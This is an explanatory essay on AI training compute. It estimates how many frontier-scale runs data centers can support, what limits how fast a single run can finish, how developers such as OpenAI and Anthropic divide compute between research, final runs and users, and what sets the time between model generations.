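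These differences compound over several years. GPT-4 came out 3.7 years before the end of November 2026. If the compute needed to match it has halved every year, Colossus 2 could now train about 950 GPT-4-level models a month. If the compute needed has fallen threefold a year, the figure is about 4,200, and if it has fallen tenfold a year, more than 360,000. The tenfold case is hard to believe, because each model would need only 4e21 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in four months.

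Epoch AI raises the same kind of doubt about its own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, are almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual saving would make the newer one about a million times as efficient. Yet the two have fairly similar designs. Its essay attributes much of the gain to better training data, some of it written by other models. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, a case from before the chatbot era, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, and the usual figures for the small model's run leave out that compute.

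The count also depends on run size because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold.

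Much of the rest, they found, depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this is a very long extrapolation because no experiment went above 1e18 FLOP. If the trend holds even roughly, a developer with a small cluster gains much less from these methods than one with a large cluster, and the rates above overstate how quickly small developers can catch up.

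### Which count to use

Experiments can be far smaller than the training run they prepare for, so a fixed size is the right basis for counting them. If each test takes 1e22 FLOP, Colossus 2 could in principle do about 150,000 a month at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. An eighteenfold increase in capacity allows 18 times as many tests of the same size.

A fixed size also suits questions about wider access, such as how many companies or governments could afford a run like GPT-4's, but answering them requires an estimate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with a GPT-4-scale run about three years after Grok 4's release. It would take less than a year and a half if the compute fell tenfold a year, and more than four and a half years if it fell twofold.

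The current-frontier count is the right one for the next generation of models, preferably with a run size somewhat above today's largest. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. If these are Grace Blackwell chips and they train one model for three months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, they will do about 6e27 FLOP. A run of that size would take two months on all of Colossus 2, or six months for any one of its three users with a third of the chips.

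## How quickly a single run can be finished

Ten times the chips can't finish a training run in a tenth of the time, because much of the work has to wait for earlier work to finish. If they could, all of Colossus 2, running at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, would do Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP in five days.

### Steps that must follow one another

Pretraining is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips run the current model on a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change to predict that text better, add up these corrections and adjust the parameters. The next step needs the adjusted parameters, so it has to wait. Any number of chips can share the work within a step, but they can't do step 500 before step 499. This sets a minimum duration:

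minimum time = (training tokens ÷ tokens per step) × time per step

Suppose a developer trains on 50 trillion tokens, with 60 million tokens in each step, which is about the batch size GPT-4 used according to speculation mentioned by Epoch AI. The run then needs about 833,000 steps. If each step takes two seconds, the run takes 19 days, no matter how many chips the developer adds.

Two seconds per training step would be quick. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary step took around 20 seconds on Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. At that pace, 833,000 steps would take more than six months.

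The formula also shows why nobody could train a GPT-4 in the 32 hours calculated for Fairwater Atlanta. With as much data as Reflection used for Beam and 60 million tokens per step, the developer would have to complete a step every 0.3 seconds.

A developer can finish a run in less than 19 days only by making the training steps larger or faster. Extra chips help with both, but each additional chip helps less than the one before.

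### How large a step can usefully be

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change. While batches are small, doubling them halves the number of steps. Eventually the added text mostly repeats what the rest of the batch has already shown, and the developer pays for arithmetic that hardly improves the step. The critical batch size marks this transition. OpenAI researchers introduced the idea in 2018, and Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, derive this formula from their work:

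$D = D_{\min}(1 + B/B_{\text{crit}})$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, $B$ is the batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size and $D_{\min}$ is the number of tokens needed with very small batches. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens, and so twice the minimum compute. The number of steps, $D/B$, can never fall below $D_{\min}/B_{\text{crit}}$.

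Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* extends this result to a run of 2,000 trillion tokens and gets a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. For comparison, it gives the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 as 63 million tokens.

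By the same rule, the critical batch size for the 50-trillion-token run would be about 150 million tokens. The table shows what happens if the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that each step still takes two seconds.

| Tokens per step | Chips compared with the first case | Tokens needed for the same loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1× | 50 trillion | 19 days |
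| 150 million | 2.5× | 71 trillion | 11 days |
| 600 million | 10× | 179 trillion | 7 days |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.5 days |

So ten times the chips make this run a little under three times shorter, and it uses 3.6 times as much computing.

These numbers are rough because they come from experiments on models with at most a few billion parameters. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the 2018 theory itself no longer fits how developers train, since they now adjust the size of parameter updates on a different schedule.

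Other recent work suggests that developers can use larger batches than they used to. The critical batch size grows during a run, so Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, started with small batches and gradually enlarged them. They trained a model with a billion parameters to a slightly better loss than the original run had reached, in 43% fewer steps. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) finds that Muon, a newer optimizer (the rule that turns corrections into parameter changes), works better with large batches than AdamW, the usual choice. If a frontier run could also take 43% fewer steps, the 19 days would become 11.

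### Communication between chips

A developer can also divide the same batch among more chips. Each chip then does less arithmetic per step but still has to exchange results with the others, so the exchange takes up a growing share of the time.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) found in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that when the volume of data moving between chips is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times the chips would train a model only about five times as fast. When the bottleneck is latency (the delay before a message arrives or a calculation starts), more chips don't speed up training.

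Each delay is only a few microseconds, but a model's layers have to run in order, so the delays add up. Epoch AI estimates that they would total about 400 microseconds per layer in an enormous future cluster, or 0.04 seconds per step for a model with 100 layers. Steps could therefore be much shorter than two seconds in principle, but the chips would be idle for most of each step.

Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumptions, utilization starts to fall noticeably when a three-month run exceeds about 1e28 FLOP, and no three-month run could exceed about 1e31 FLOP. The first threshold grows with the square of the run's duration, so for a one-month run it would be nine times lower, at about 1e27 FLOP, which is close to the estimated size of the largest runs of 2026. It also grows with the square of the batch size. Their simplified calculation assumes only 4 million tokens per batch,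 so developers who use much larger batches could do larger runs than these figures suggest before utilization falls.

Many newer models require more communication between GPUs because they use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. This saves arithmetic, but the parts are on different GPUs, which have to exchange data at every mixture-of-experts layer. NVIDIA warns that the delays can grow until adding GPUs no longer speeds up training. NVIDIA sells equipment meant to solve this problem, but its explanation is consistent with the earlier theory.

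### Hardware failures

In ordinary pretraining, if one chip fails, they all stop, reload a saved copy of the model and continue from there. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Automatic recovery kept the lost time below 10%.

Larger clusters fail more often. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour, according to an estimate in *MCCL* (2026).

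Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta lost 3% to 5% of its training time on 32,000 GPUs. On 100,000, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The larger cluster would then do the work of 44,000 GPUs that never failed, compared with about 31,000 for the smaller one, so about three times as many GPUs would train only about 1.4 times as fast.

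Meta's solution was to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. The repaired group copies the latest parameters from the other groups and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time to 80%. Meta checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

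Some faults slow a run down without stopping it. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Throughout a slowdown, the other chips may have to wait for the slow ones. Chips can also make arithmetic errors without warning. At Meta, such errors and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

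### Practice tasks that take hours

Reinforcement learning has its own minimum duration. The model has to finish an attempt at a task before the training process can score the attempt and update the model. If attempts take four hours and the model needs 500 rounds, each building on the one before, training takes 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. More chips allow more attempts per round, but each round still takes four hours.

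A long attempt is hard to speed up because the model writes one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take almost three hours. If the task involves software, the model may also have to wait for programs to compile and tests to run, which a larger cluster of AI chips doesn't speed up. If each round took four hours, Reflection's four weeks of reinforcement learning for Beam would have fit only 168 consecutive rounds.

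Developers can overlap the rounds by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish. The model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself, which become less useful as the model changes. Attempts within a round are independent, and Epoch AI notes that they are easier to spread over many chips than pretraining is. Having many chips therefore helps a lot with practicing many tasks at once, but does much less to shorten the longest tasks.

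### Why developers don't train for years

A developer short of chips could train for longer. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a mistake beyond a certain length, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will have a better model by the same date.

The simplest version of the model by Sevilla and colleagues assumes that a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline, and buys all its chips at the start. Waiting gets it more computing power per dollar but leaves less time to use it. If computing power per dollar grows exponentially at a rate $g$ per year, the best length for a run is $1/g$ years. Sevilla and colleagues put the rate for hardware at 0.28, which gives 3.6 years. Adding 0.54 for better algorithms shortens this to 1.2 years, which is the source of their often-quoted limit of 14 to 15 months.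 If budgets are growing as well, the best length is only 6.5 months, because waiting also brings more money. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer spends the new money on chips during the run, which gives 10.2 months.

The nine-month limit comes from a later update by Epoch AI, which assumed that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. Epoch left out budget growth because developers can add new chips partway through a run. The result is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the same formula would give 4.6 months. That is probably too short, because developers can apply new post-training methods to a model whose pretraining began before those methods existed.

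Readers of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong objected that developers save their models regularly and can resume training on newer chips with newer methods. Another reader replied that developers fit a model's design to the chips they plan to use, and that some early choices are hard to undo. When OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program from scratch with its final methods, the new version beat the old one in 98% of games after 20% as much training. OpenAI had kept changing the old version while it trained. Starting again with the final design would have taken less training, but OpenAI had to work out that design first.

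The model's assumptions about hardware are also too simple. New generations of chips come out every year or two, so a developer who waits three months often gets nothing better. Chips are also still valuable after a run, which makes it less costly to buy many of them for a short one. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't fit a developer who rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity. Such a developer would do best to wait and then train briefly on many chips. Sevilla and colleagues' argument is a good reason to avoid very long runs, but a poor guide to the length a developer will choose. A company worried about its competitors may stop well before nine months.

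### One run over several sites

Spreading a run over several sites gives a developer more chips without waiting for one enormous data center. Usually, each site gets its own copy of the model and a share of every batch. At the end of each step, the sites exchange their corrections to keep the copies identical. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 in neighboring buildings, and NVIDIA has tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

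On Meta's network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta therefore keeps the most frequent exchanges inside one building and sends only the corrections from one building to another.

Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, with 23 sites in the eastern United States connected by a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and do 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. Each step would take just under five seconds, and exchanging the corrections would add at most a quarter of a second, so the run would take up to 5% longer than on a single site. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

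The same quarter of a second would lengthen a two-second step by up to 12%, so distance matters more to a developer trying to finish quickly, unless the developer pays for a faster network. Separate sites also mean more equipment that can fail, more complicated software and more permits. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer one large campus when they can get enough power for it. Training across several sites still requires consecutive steps, about 1.8 million of them in Epoch AI's example.

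### How long runs take in practice

A frontier pretraining run in 2026 probably takes between one and nine months. The lower end allows for a few weeks of consecutive steps plus failures and waiting, and the upper end is Epoch AI's limit. The runs with known durations fell in the lower half of this range or lasted slightly less than a month.

| Run | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released 2023) | About 25,000 A100s | 90 to 100 days |
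| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 16,000 H100s | 72 days |
| ByteDance production run (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | Three months |
| Meta run with 2 trillion parameters (reported 2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | About 74 days |
| Beam pretraining (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | Under four weeks |

The GPT-4 figures come from a leak that Transformer reports. The 74 days for Meta's run is inferred from its failure records. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions and give a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with the usual eight GPUs per server, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days if they all belong to one run.

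The three recent runs were not the largest of their time, and Beam's was far smaller than GPT-4's. Durations for the largest runs are harder to find. The ten-week figure for Grok 4 is only a calculation, and OpenAI hasn't published a duration for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI's trend of 1.4-fold yearly growth in training time suggests that the largest runs should be longer than any of these. Epoch AI estimated that rate, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 1.5, from 38 models that were each among the five largest when they came out. The trend would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Another Epoch AI analysis puts year-long runs around 2029. Those dates imply that a typical frontier run should now last five to seven months. Either the largest developers are training for much longer than the others, or they have stopped lengthening their runs and rely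 on adding chips.

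## How developers divide computing between experiments, final runs and users

A developer usually trains its next big model on only a small share of its chips. It uses the rest to serve users, test ideas, generate training data and train models it will never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on research compute, which includes everything except serving users, and that only about 10% of that money went to the final training runs of released models.

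### Where the 10% comes from

In September 2024, OpenAI showed investors documents, later seen by journalists, that put its spending for the year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models) and $1 billion for research. These figures relied on projections for the last three months of the year. OpenAI had spread its research costs over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only the part it charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for training and research $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the costs over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall from 10% to 8%.

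Epoch AI then estimated the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give about $400 million, out of roughly $500 million for all the final runs. Using the lowest value in every range gives $130 million for GPT-4.5, and using the highest gives $1.2 billion. The true share for final runs in 2024 could therefore be well above or below 10%, but it is very unlikely to be near half.

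Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. They put OpenAI's share at 9.6%.

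The listing documents give total spending but not the cost of each model, so Denain and Wu converted the models' training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that most of the models were trained at 16-bit precision on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections. They put utilization for pretraining at 15% to 35% and the price at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. A run of 1e24 FLOP would then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. To get a range for the total, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values. Each time, they used the same price and utilization for every model, because a wrong guess about the market would push all the cost estimates in the same direction.

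MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies'. That is a lower bound, because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's share may be slightly too high, since its disclosed total covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware that Z.ai owns.

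The sample is small, but final runs took less than a quarter of research spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others, works in a different country and sells different products.

### Spending, chip time and FLOP

Final runs can account for a larger share of a developer's FLOP than of its spending, because they keep their chips busy. Chips that run experiments often sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If final runs take 10% of the chip time at 40% utilization and everything else averages 20%, the final runs do 18% of the arithmetic.

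The cost of a FLOP also depends on the type of work. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. With values near the middle of each range, one FLOP of reinforcement learning costs two to seven times as much as one FLOP of pretraining. A company that shifts from pretraining to reinforcement learning could therefore spend more money on fewer FLOPs.

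Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, so the final run accounts for 25% to 83% of the total. This share is much higher than Epoch AI's 10%, but the two estimates cover different things. Cottier and colleagues counted the computing used to develop individual models up to about GPT-4's time. Epoch AI compared spending on final runs with everything a company spends on research, including work that leads to no product.

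The share of spending is more useful than the share of FLOP for estimating how many final runs a fleet can supply. Chips cost about the same per hour whatever they do, so 10% of the spending buys roughly 10% of the chip time. The utilization of the final runs then determines how many FLOP they perform in that time.

### What the experiments are for

Denain and Wu say the other 77% to 90% pays for things that include experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. They don't say what each costs, but a rough calculation can suggest which are expensive.

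If each small trial takes 1e22 FLOP, ten thousand of them would take 1e26 FLOP, or about 8% of a final run of 1.3e27 FLOP. Small trials alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research as on final runs, even if the chips were idle most of the time.

Scaling tests take much more compute. In these tests, developers try the promising ideas on a series of larger and larger models, like Reflection's ladder. Suppose each model takes three times as much compute as the one before, and the last takes a tenth as much as the final run. The whole series then takes about 15% as much compute as the final run, most of it for the last model. Seven such series would use more compute than the final run.

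Developers also run experiments to prepare for a final run. People in the field often call these "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI. They can use the planned design, data and software on a large number of chips, because some problems don't show up in small tests. For example, the loss may suddenly rise after weeks of steady training, or the network may slow down once tens of thousands of chips are exchanging data.

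Developers produce synthetic data by running an existing model to write problems, solutions or explanations for training the next one. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic that training on it does, but the chips run at lower utilization.

Companies also train models that they don't release. They use some to train smaller models, while others turn out worse than hoped. Epoch AI counts a full-size model that is never released as an experiment. If OpenAI had decided against releasing GPT-4.5, the share for final runs in 2024 would have been about 2% instead of 10%, even though the computing done would have been the same.

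### Research and users

OpenAI's 2024 figures imply that research took about 74% of its computing budget. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

According to leaked accounts reported by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, and its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If both amounts were entirely for computing, research took 59% of the total. Either amount could include other costs, so this is reasonably consistent with an even split between research and serving users.

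Both figures leave out the chips that run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says this capacity may be up to about 25% as large as OpenAI's own fleet. Including it would lower the 2025 research share to about 40%, but OpenAI may not be able to use those chips for research.

The prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public gives more recent figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers accounted for 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for at most another 7%. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and internal use. The share for training and experiments is somewhat smaller, because internal use includes Anthropic's staff working with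 Claude.

| Developer and period | Spending on compute | Share for research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66%, including internal use |

Epoch AI collected the 2025 Anthropic figures from press reports. Anthropic's prospectus later put that year's compute and infrastructure spending at $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), so the press reports were about 7% too low.

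Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, yet the share of its computing that went to users, including free ones, fell from at most 49% to at most 34%. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it had, so weak demand doesn't explain the fall. The company could have served more customers by doing less research, which means the split partly reflects how much computing it chose to keep for research.

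Spending has since become a worse guide to how many chips Anthropic uses. Its compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, including $5 billion for short-term capacity that cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour, that $5 billion, about half of the bill, would have bought about a third of the chip time.

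### From a fleet to finished models

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimated mainly from the company's own figures for electrical power. The formula for runs per month gives the fleet's theoretical output at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization:

1.743 million × 1.979e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.63 million seconds ≈ 3.6e27 FLOP per month

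3.6e27 FLOP per month ÷ 1.3e27 FLOP per run ≈ 2.8 runs per month

If half of the fleet does research and a tenth of that half does final runs, the number falls to 0.14 a month:

2.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14 runs per month, or one about every seven months

OpenAI's real schedule may be quite different from this illustration, which combines the company's 2025 split of computing between research and users with its 2024 share for final runs. The run size is a guess about the largest models of early 2026. The table shows how many months would pass between final runs with other shares.

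| Share of research compute for final runs | 30% of fleet for research | 50% of fleet for research | 70% of fleet for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 1.4 months | 1 month |

Epoch AI's 90% range for the fleet is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. That range alone means the wait between large runs could be about six to ten months, rather than seven. The computing set aside for final runs also has to cover smaller models. If the largest model takes four-fifths of it, as GPT-4.5 probably did, the wait is closer to nine months.

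The 10% is an average over time. A three-month run of this size would use 24% of the research half of the fleet while it lasted. The developer could then use all of those chips for experiments for four months, which would bring the average down to 10%. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra would have made up 14% of OpenAI's whole end-2025 fleet.

The fleet has grown since then. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. If the extra spending also triples the fleet, the same shares would allow a run of 1.3e27 FLOP every 2.4 months, or a run three times as large every seven months.

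### Whether a developer in a hurry could do more final runs

The low share for final runs is largely a choice. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). This flexibility has practical limits, because a large run needs many chips on a fast network and Anthropic's chips come from four suppliers. But a company that wanted to use twice as many chips for final runs could probably do so.

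Taking chips from users would be expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue. Moving half of that computing to research would have increased research compute by about 20% and could have cost the company around $8 billion in sales. Anthropic also needs the revenue to pay for its chips, since its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity.

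Taking chips from experiments does much less harm at first. Raising the share of research compute used for final runs from 10% to 20% doubles the computing for those runs and cuts the computing for other research by only a ninth. Raising the share from 10% to 50% gives final runs five times as much and cuts other research by 44%.

Cutting the computing for experiments slows progress in methods. If progress is proportional to that computing, a year's worth of improvements takes 13.5 months after a cut of a ninth and almost 22 months after a cut of 44%. Suppose a developer's methods normally become three times as efficient each year. After a year with the 44% cut, it would need about 1.6 times as much compute for the same result as it would have needed without the cut. But it has five times as much compute for final runs, so by this estimate it would stay ahead of where it would otherwise have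 been for a little over three years. If methods normally improve tenfold a year, the advantage would last about a year and a half.

This calculation probably makes a sprint look better than it is, because it assumes that progress is smooth and that more compute can make up for missing ideas. GPT-5 outperformed the much larger GPT-4.5 at many tasks thanks to post-training methods developed through experiments. A developer that had cut those experiments to free up compute for a larger version of GPT-4.5 might have ended up with a worse model. It could have copied the methods from a competitor later, but it would have struggled to get ahead that way.

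However, researchers would presumably drop their least promising experiments first, so a small cut might do less harm than the calculation suggests. A developer in a hurry could therefore realistically double the share of computing for final runs to half for a few months, but keeping it there for several years would be much riskier.

Cutting back on rehearsals before a final run is a poor way to save money. A run of 1.3e27 FLOP takes about 456 million H100-hours at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, or around $900 million at $2 an hour. A rehearsal that costs a tenth as much pays for itself if it lowers the chance of wasting the whole run by more than ten percentage points. It is worth even more to a developer in a hurry, because repeating a failed three-month run takes another three months.

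## What sets the time between one generation and the next

OpenAI has trained three new generations since GPT-4 (GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), about one every 14 months. It had enough computing power for many more runs of GPT-4's size. But each new generation needs more computing power than the last, and research, training and testing also take time.

### From research to release

Work on a generation starts with experiments to choose the model's design, data and training methods. Pretraining, post-training, testing and release follow, and this order is mostly fixed for any one model. The developer has to settle on a design before pretraining, because many later changes would mean starting again. Post-training is done on a pretrained model, and the final tests have to be run on the model the developer intends to release.

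During pretraining, staff can prepare for reinforcement learning by writing the tasks and scoring programs and trying them on a smaller model. They can't finish the preparation that way, because a larger model needs more time and computing for each round of practice, as Epoch AI points out.

Testing can start before training ends. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company tightened its security, paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules and arranged for government agencies and outside groups to test the model. It released Astra four weeks later, at first to a limited set of organizations.

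A developer can also release a model in steps. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before it came out in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Subscribers then got the model before outside programmers did, because OpenAI was still working on safeguards for the programmers' version. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement.

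Much more overlap is possible between one generation and the next. Researchers can run experiments for the next model while the current one trains, and a developer with enough chips can pretrain one model while it post-trains another. OpenAI probably overlapped two generations in 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts Astra's training at 90 to 120 days. If most of that was over by the August 7 announcement, the run began between early April and early May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so it must have designed Astra while still finishing GPT-5.5.

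The drawback is that the developer has to choose the next design before it knows how well the current model will do. A developer that waits for the results can avoid repeating a mistake, but its next model will come out later.

### A simple model of the interval

Suppose the research for a generation takes nine months. The run and its testing take another eight: four for pretraining, two for post-training and two for tests. Meanwhile, the developer's computing capacity needs 12 months to grow enough for the larger run. If all of this overlaps, the slowest part sets the interval between generations:

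interval = longest of (9, 12, 8) = 12 months

Each model takes at least 17 months from the first experiments to release, but a new one can still come out every 12 months. If nothing overlaps, the times add up:

interval = 9 + 12 + 8 = 29 months

For most developers, the time between generations should be closer to 12 months than to 29, because new chips keep arriving while researchers work. The overlap won't be complete, since some research on the next model depends on the results of the last one.

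When the parts overlap fully, the interval shortens only if the slowest part speeds up. If capacity grew fast enough to make the larger run possible after six months, the interval would fall to nine months, because research would then be the slowest part. More chips beyond that would shorten the interval only if they also made research faster.

The eight months for the run and its testing are a less strict limit, because a developer can start a second run before it finishes testing the first if it has chips for both. Each run still takes a minimum amount of time, but releases can be closer together than the length of a run.

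### Why growth matters more than size

Assume that a developer's capacity grows $G$-fold a year and that each generation needs $g$ times as much computing as the one before. Every run uses the same share of the developer's chips for the same number of months. The next run is then possible once capacity has grown $g$-fold. If that takes $T$ years,

$G^T = g$

$T = \ln g / \ln G$

With fourfold annual growth, a tenfold step takes 2.30 / 1.39 ≈ 1.7 years and a threefold step takes about 0.8 years. The table gives the interval for several growth rates.

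| Yearly growth in capacity | Threefold step | Tenfold step | Hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3.3-fold | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 5-fold | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The lowest rate is the growth since 2024 in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 3.3-fold rate is the trend for the largest site. One developer's fleet can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while, but only by taking a larger share of it.

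The formula includes the fleet's growth rate but not its size. A developer with ten times as many chips as a rival can train models ten times as large, but if both fleets grow at the same rate, the interval between generations will be the same for both. Likewise, if Colossus 2 could do 7 or 700 GPT-4-scale runs a month instead of 73, a tenfold step would take just as long, provided capacity grew at the same rate.

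A one-time increase in capacity brings later generations forward without making them more frequent. If a developer doubles its fleet overnight and then returns to fourfold yearly growth, every later generation can come half a year earlier (ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5). Doubling the share of research compute that goes to final runs, for example from 10% to 20%, has the same effect.

OpenAI's next large run could be an example of this. The planned 400,000 GPUs would be four times as many as Astra used, an increase that takes a year at fourfold yearly growth. But Stargate Abilene, where OpenAI trained Astra, already has about a million H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity of 400,000 Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI could start the run now if it could free the whole site for it. For the generation after that, it would need to add chips, use several sites or train for longer.

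Developers don't need a new type of chip for each generation. Epoch AI found that chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward have trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. These designs stayed in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years.

Better methods shorten the interval if a generation means a given gain in ability rather than a given amount of computing. If methods become $A$ times as efficient each year, the formula becomes

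$T = \ln g / (\ln G + \ln A)$

If a developer's computing capacity grows fourfold a year and the efficiency of its training methods grows threefold, it could increase effective compute tenfold every 11 months. Without the efficiency gains, each tenfold increase would take 20 months.

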